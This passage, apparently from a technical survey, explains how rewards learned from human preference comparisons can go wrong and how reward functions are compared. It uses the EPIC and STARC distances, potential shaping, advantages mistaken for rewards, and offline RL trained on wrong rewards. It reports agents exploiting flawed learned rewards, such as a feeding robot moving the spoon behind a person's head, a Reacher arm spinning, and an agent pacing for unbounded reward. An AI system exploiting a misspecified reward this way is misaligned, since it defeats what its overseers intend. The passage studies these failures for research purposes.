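In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded spoons approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a decrease in the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. Moving towards the mouth almost always reduced this distance in the recordings, but it keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the learned reward encouraged the robot to move the spoon behind the person's head. In Reacher, good behaviour was weakly correlated with fast joint movements, and the agent learned to fold its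 arm and spin. The recordings contained hardly any behaviour like this, so the accuracy figures did not reveal the problem.

More comparisons helped in some tasks but not others. Increasing the number from 780 to 52,326 raised success in feeding from 6% to 60%, but success in itch scratching never exceeded about 1%. HalfCheetah, a running robot whose benchmark reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, was the exception to the general pattern. With the largest dataset, its learned reward correctly rated the good policy above the one the agent had learned, so Tien and colleagues attribute the agent's poor performance to reinforcement learning. A simple reward like this, based on something the model can observe directly, is evidently easier to recover.

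Changing what the reward model could observe had large effects. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved Reacher. It didn't help with feeding, where the model's error involved a relevant input. In another feeding test, the agent succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4% when it couldn't. An agent trained on the benchmark reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. Human raters could cause the same failure by reacting to something on screen that the recorded state omits, however they weight the steps.

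Tien and colleagues also tried imperfect raters, including one who gave slightly less weight to earlier steps. They report that such imperfections made policies much worse while accuracy stayed high. Unequal weighting can therefore make the problem worse, although the experiments with perfect labels show that learned rewards can go wrong without it.

These results also affect how to read a plot of predicted against true rewards, because a reward model can look better on recorded behaviour and still be a worse guide for an agent that does something new. Tien and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller reward model with the benchmark reward using EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions while ignoring differences that can't affect the best policy. The larger model was closer to the benchmark reward on the states in its training data (0.21 versus 0.23), but further away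 on the states that agents visited during reinforcement learning (0.71 versus 0.60).

Better comparisons can reduce this kind of error without changing the preference formula. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks with misleading features. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. In recordings where the agent walks to the goal and stops, the water becomes calm at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water, and an agent trained on that reward could stop anywhere.

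Their method chooses the recordings expected to be most informative about the reward and sorts them into a complete ranking, which yields many comparisons from a few answers. It keeps the equal-weight sum. In a task where the agent must cross a gap in a row of lava, its average return was 17.7, against 8.7 for the standard approach. The standard approach's results varied far more across its five runs because the reward model learned the wrong goal in some of them. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, and no method did well at a task that required finding the right door. The labels already followed the equal-weight formula, so the improvement came from asking about different recordings and could not have come from correcting the weights.

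## Does a wrong per-step reward lead to a worse policy?

A learned reward can differ from the benchmark reward at nearly every step and still lead to the best possible policy. Tien and colleagues found that a learned reward can also predict almost every preference correctly and lead to a poor policy. How much a wrong reward harms the policy depends on the kind of error and on how the policy is trained.

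### Different rewards with the same best policies

Multiplying every reward by a positive number leaves the best policies unchanged, and so does adding a constant if all episodes have the same length. A less obvious change with the same property is potential-based shaping. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state and adds the change in potential to each reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

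Suppose an agent in a corridor loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, with no discounting, and each square's potential is the negative of its distance from the goal.

| Step | Original reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Into a wall, without moving | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Away from the goal | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If the agent starts three steps away and walks straight to the goal, its total is −3 under the original reward and 0 under the shaped one. If it first takes a step back, it needs five steps, and the totals are −5 and −2. Shaping adds 3 to the total in both cases because the potentials of the squares in between cancel, leaving only the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. Every route from the same starting point to the goal gains the same amount, so the best route doesn't change.

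A plot of the shaped reward against the original would show no correlation, because the true reward is always −1 while the predictions are 0, −1 and −2. So An and colleagues' plot of predicted against true reward can't show on its own that the reward model had lost anything that matters. The agent that stood still after training on 200 labels is better evidence of harm.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also point out in *STARC* that two reward functions can be numerically close and still lead to opposite behaviour. If one gives 0.01 for each step towards a goal and −0.01 for each step away, and the other does the reverse, they never differ by more than 0.02. According to the same paper, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if they differ only by positive scaling, by shaping, and by how they divide an action's reward among its possible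 outcomes while keeping its expected reward the same. For example, the lottery ticket from the discussion of regret can have a reward of 98 for winning and −2 for losing, or −1 either way.

A reward that isn't equivalent to the true one can still produce the right behaviour in a particular environment, so a good policy in the test environment doesn't prove that the reward is good. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the agent can reach A, nobody will notice the mistake. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

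### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance to ignore scaling, shaping and constants. The calculation first puts each reward function into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn at random. Any potential added to $R$ cancels out, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same standard form. The second stage calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite rewards and about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards. On the states that agents visited during reinforcement learning, the larger reward model of Tien and colleagues had a distance of 0.71 from the benchmark reward,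 so it was no closer than an uncorrelated reward would be.

A small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose. Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the best policy for reward $R_B$ when the true reward is $R_A$, its return falls short of the best by at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true rewards. $K$ is large if the best policies often make transitions that are rare in the set used for the comparison. The guarantee is loose. Even if $K$ is 1 and all rewards are of similar size, it rules nothing out unless the distance is below about 1/8, because two policies' returns can't differ by more than twice the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$.

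A large distance between the learned reward and the true one doesn't always lead to a worse policy. If the environment moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, all policies can earn the same return, and in that case an error in the reward can't make the policy worse. Gleave and colleagues conclude that no distance between rewards can guarantee a minimum loss of return in every environment.

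EPIC also pairs states without checking that the agent can move from one to the other. For a walking robot, it might use the reward for going from lying down to standing in a single step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this tests a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues' family of distances, STARC, accounts for the environment's dynamics and gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss. In their experiments, STARC distances tracked that loss more closely than EPIC did. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses how to compare rewards when only a few of the possible transitions are available.

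All these distances compare the learned reward with the true reward, so they can be computed only when the true reward is known. This is possible in a benchmark, where the designers wrote the reward down, but nobody can do the same for the reward behind a human rater's preferences.

### When a reward model learns advantages

The shaped rewards in the corridor are the optimal advantages, which are 0 for the best action, −1 for walking into a wall and −2 for stepping away. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that if people judge clips by regret, the equal-weight pipeline learns an approximation of these advantages. The second stage then uses this approximation as the reward.

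With exact advantages, this mistake doesn't change which policies are best. Since no advantage is above 0, the highest total an agent can collect is 0, and it gets this only by always choosing a best action. This holds for any discount factor, because choosing a worse action now can't increase later rewards above 0.

Learning from the advantage can even be easier than learning from the true reward. Knox and colleagues call the advantage "highly shaped" because the immediate reward identifies the best action, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead. They trained agents in 100 small grids with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. The agents learned faster from learned advantages than from the true reward. However, the advantages were learned from 100,000 error-free synthetic preferences per grid, far more than people would normally provide.

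This may explain why equal weighting often works even though it describes people's choices poorly, but only if people judge by something close to regret. In the delivery study, people gave the van's starting position only about half as much weight as its final position. A sum of per-step numbers can include the value of the final position only if it subtracts the value of the starting position with the same weight, so no such reward model could match those choices exactly. The argument also fails if people judge by regret as Cho and colleagues define it, which assumes that the clip's own policy continues after each step. If that policy is poor, even the best action can score below zero, and the proof no longer applies.

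Learned advantages are also only approximate. A particularly harmful error is a constant $c$ added to every advantage, which can't be detected by comparing clips of equal length. In the corridor, a step towards the goal would earn $c$ and a step away $c - 2$, so walking back and forth once would earn $2c - 2$. If $c$ is 1.2, each round trip earns 0.4, and without discounting the agent can collect unlimited reward by pacing forever. If $c$ is below 1, pacing loses reward and the agent goes to the goal.

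The same error can have the opposite effect in a task that the agent should continue indefinitely. If every loop has a negative total reward, the agent ends the episode as soon as it can.

Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 90 small grids, with synthetic preferences that followed regret. They compared the usual pipeline with a simpler method that treats the learned numbers as advantages and always picks the action with the highest advantage. Adding a constant to the learned numbers can't affect the simpler method, because it raises every action equally. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which method would do better from whether the best loop had a positive total and whether the right policy was to finish. In the other two, both methods were nearly optimal. When the researchers shifted the learned numbers so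 that the best action in every state had a value of exactly 0, the difference disappeared.

That correction is safe only if people judge by regret. A more neutral remedy, which helps to fix the constant, is to include clips that continue after an episode ends, with the agent staying in a final state and earning nothing. In 30 larger grids, the usual pipeline performed poorly without these clips and much better with them, while the simpler method did about equally well either way. In the published version of the paper, Knox and colleagues (2024) state that when episodes vary in length, mistaking advantage for reward works only with this change to the data, which they describe as uncommon. They also report that the simpler method outperformed every method that used reinforcement learning. Even with the extra clips, the learned reward often had an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing.

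Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next response, which amounts to a discount factor of 0, even though a conversation has many turns. Ignoring the later turns is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but if it is an advantage, choosing the highest-scoring response is already optimal.

### How errors about people affect the learned reward

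Knox and colleagues analyse one mistaken assumption about how people judge. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how much damage mistaken assumptions about people can do in general. They study demonstrations, in which a person performs the task and a learner infers the reward from the person's actions.

Their first result is that, however small the error in the model of the person, there is a case with continuous actions where the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The construction slightly changes how the person behaves, making exactly the recorded actions much more likely under the true reward. Each change covers such a narrow range of actions that the overall behaviour hardly differs, but the learner has only the recorded actions to work from and so infers the wrong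 reward. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice. The construction also doesn't carry over directly to comparisons, because a choice between two clips has no such narrow ranges of actions.

Their second result limits the error. If $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

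where $\pi^*$ describes how the person really behaves and $\tilde\pi$ how the learner thinks they behave. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the difference between the two and is 0 if they are identical. The bound is linear in the divergence, but it limits the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error requires a divergence only a quarter as large.

The bound depends on two conditions:

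- **A unique answer.** Only one reward parameter fits the person's behaviour best.
- **Strong log-concavity.** If we plot the logarithm of the probability of any action against the reward parameters, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least an amount set by $c$. This must hold for both the person and the learner's model.

To apply the bound to comparisons, we can treat the choice of a clip as the action. For clips of equal length, the first condition then fails unless the learner fixes the constant in advance, because the constant is unknown. Whether the second condition holds depends on what people neglect. Someone who never watches the first half of a clip adds up the rewards in the second half, which is still a sum with fixed weights. With a logistic formula and sufficiently varied clips, such a sum satisfies the second condition on average over the data, which is enough for the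 proof.

Someone who judges a clip by its worst step violates the log-concavity condition. Suppose a clip contains one step of kind A and one of kind B, and the rater compares it with a clip worth 0. If A is worth −4 and B is worth 4, or the reverse, the rater rejects the clip 98% of the time. Log-concavity would require a rejection rate of at least 98% halfway between these cases, where both kinds are worth 0, but the actual rate is 50%. Hong and colleagues' example of a person who violates the condition similarly involves taking the larger of two values.

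The bound therefore covers people who neglect fixed parts of a clip, but not people whose attention depends on what happens in it. The second case is the more damaging version of An and colleagues' objection. Without the bound, the error may still be small, but the extreme-step rater shows that it can be large enough to stop a robot from walking.

Even when the bound holds, it limits the error in the reward parameters, not the resulting loss in performance. Hong and colleagues avoid bounding performance because in some environments a small error in the reward can lead to a much worse policy. Conversely, two reward parameters can be far apart and still have the same best policies, for example if one is a positive multiple of the other.

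Their experiments were more encouraging than the worst case. In grid tasks and a spacecraft-landing game, the reward error fell as the model of the person improved. This was also true when they based the simulated player on demonstrations from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases, such as caring too much about immediate rewards, and had a learner infer the reward from their behaviour. A learner that assumed the person was rational apart from random mistakes could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed random mistakes.

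One of the biases Chan and colleagues modeled, drawn from research on duration neglect, makes a simulated person pursue the highest single reward instead of the largest total. If their results carry over to comparisons, even a rough model of how people neglect parts of a clip might improve on equal weighting. But they used only simulated demonstrations, and planning one's own actions around a single reward is different from judging someone else's clip by one moment.

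Biased behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the learner models the bias correctly. In a driving task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned far ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the learner could do little better than guess. A short-sighted driver behaved differently depending on the reward, and the learner's average score was equivalent to giving the true reward a probability of 0.50, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

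Two papers extend this work. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning a task and whose average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks to zero. In general, watching this person reveals only the preferred action in each state, not how the other actions compare. That is enough to find a good policy in the same environment, but not to work out what to do when the preferred action is no longer available. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses comparisons when the learner can't observe the full state and has to estimate it. Errors in the estimates add to the error that the learned reward already has from too few labels, and more labels alone would not remove this added error.

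### When offline training hardly uses the reward

Offline methods can produce good policies even when the reward contains no information about the task. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in standard offline datasets with either the dataset's average or zero. The table shows results for one of the four algorithms they tested. Scores are comparable only within a row.

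| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay: one-legged robot | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 |
| hopper-medium: one-legged robot | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| halfcheetah-medium: running robot | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| maze2d-umaze: ball in a small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| maze2d-medium: ball in a larger maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

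On the robot datasets, policies trained with a constant reward did about as well as those trained with the true reward. In the mazes, they did little better than a random policy, or worse. Shin and colleagues explain that many offline algorithms resemble imitation, and show that the one used here becomes pure imitation when all rewards are zero. Imitation works if the recordings mostly show the right behaviour. The maze recordings show a ball travelling to many places, so the agent needs a reward to know which destination matters.

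Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) also tried random rewards and the negative of the true reward in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. On several datasets, agents trained on these wrong rewards did much better than imitation, and a few did better than agents trained on the true reward.

Li and colleagues attribute this to cautious algorithms and biased data. Offline algorithms avoid actions that lead to situations missing from the recordings, because the data doesn't show what would happen there. When a walking robot falls, its recording stops, so the data contains nothing after the fall. An agent that tries to stay in familiar situations for as long as possible therefore learns not to fall, and in these tasks the robots that stay up longest also tend to get the most reward. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently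 cautious algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy even when trained on a wrong reward, if all the policies that stay within the data are good.

The effect was weaker on the medium-replay datasets, which mix recordings from policies of different skill, so a policy can stay within the data in many ways. On most datasets of the running robot, whose recordings all have the same length, policies trained with wrong rewards did no better than imitation. The effect also depended on the algorithm. Of the two that An and colleagues combined with Preference Transformer, IQL sometimes did well with wrong rewards, while CQL failed almost completely on the two-legged robot.

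The two studies disagree about hopper-medium-replay, the dataset that accounts for much of Preference Transformer's reported advantage. Shin and colleagues found that the true reward made no clear difference there, while Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards generally led to worse policies. The choice of algorithm may explain the disagreement, since a wrong reward can do little harm to an algorithm that barely benefits from the true one.

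A high score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned what people want, and similar scores for two reward models don't show that the models are equally good. Li and colleagues recommend training agents with wrong rewards as a control. If an agent scores 80 with the learned reward and 75 with every reward set to zero, the learned reward accounts for at most 5 points. Online training lacks the protection that such a dataset gives against wrong rewards, because the agent can explore and find behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly, as happened in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

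Shin and colleagues used the more demanding datasets to test their method, OPRL, which fits a reward model with the standard formula that weights every step equally. Six people compared clips of the ball in the larger maze to teach the agent where to go. With these people's labels, the best version of OPRL scored 123, compared with 135 for the true reward and 31 for a constant one. In this simple task, where the policy clearly depended on the reward, the equal-weight formula gave the agent most of the benefit of the true reward.
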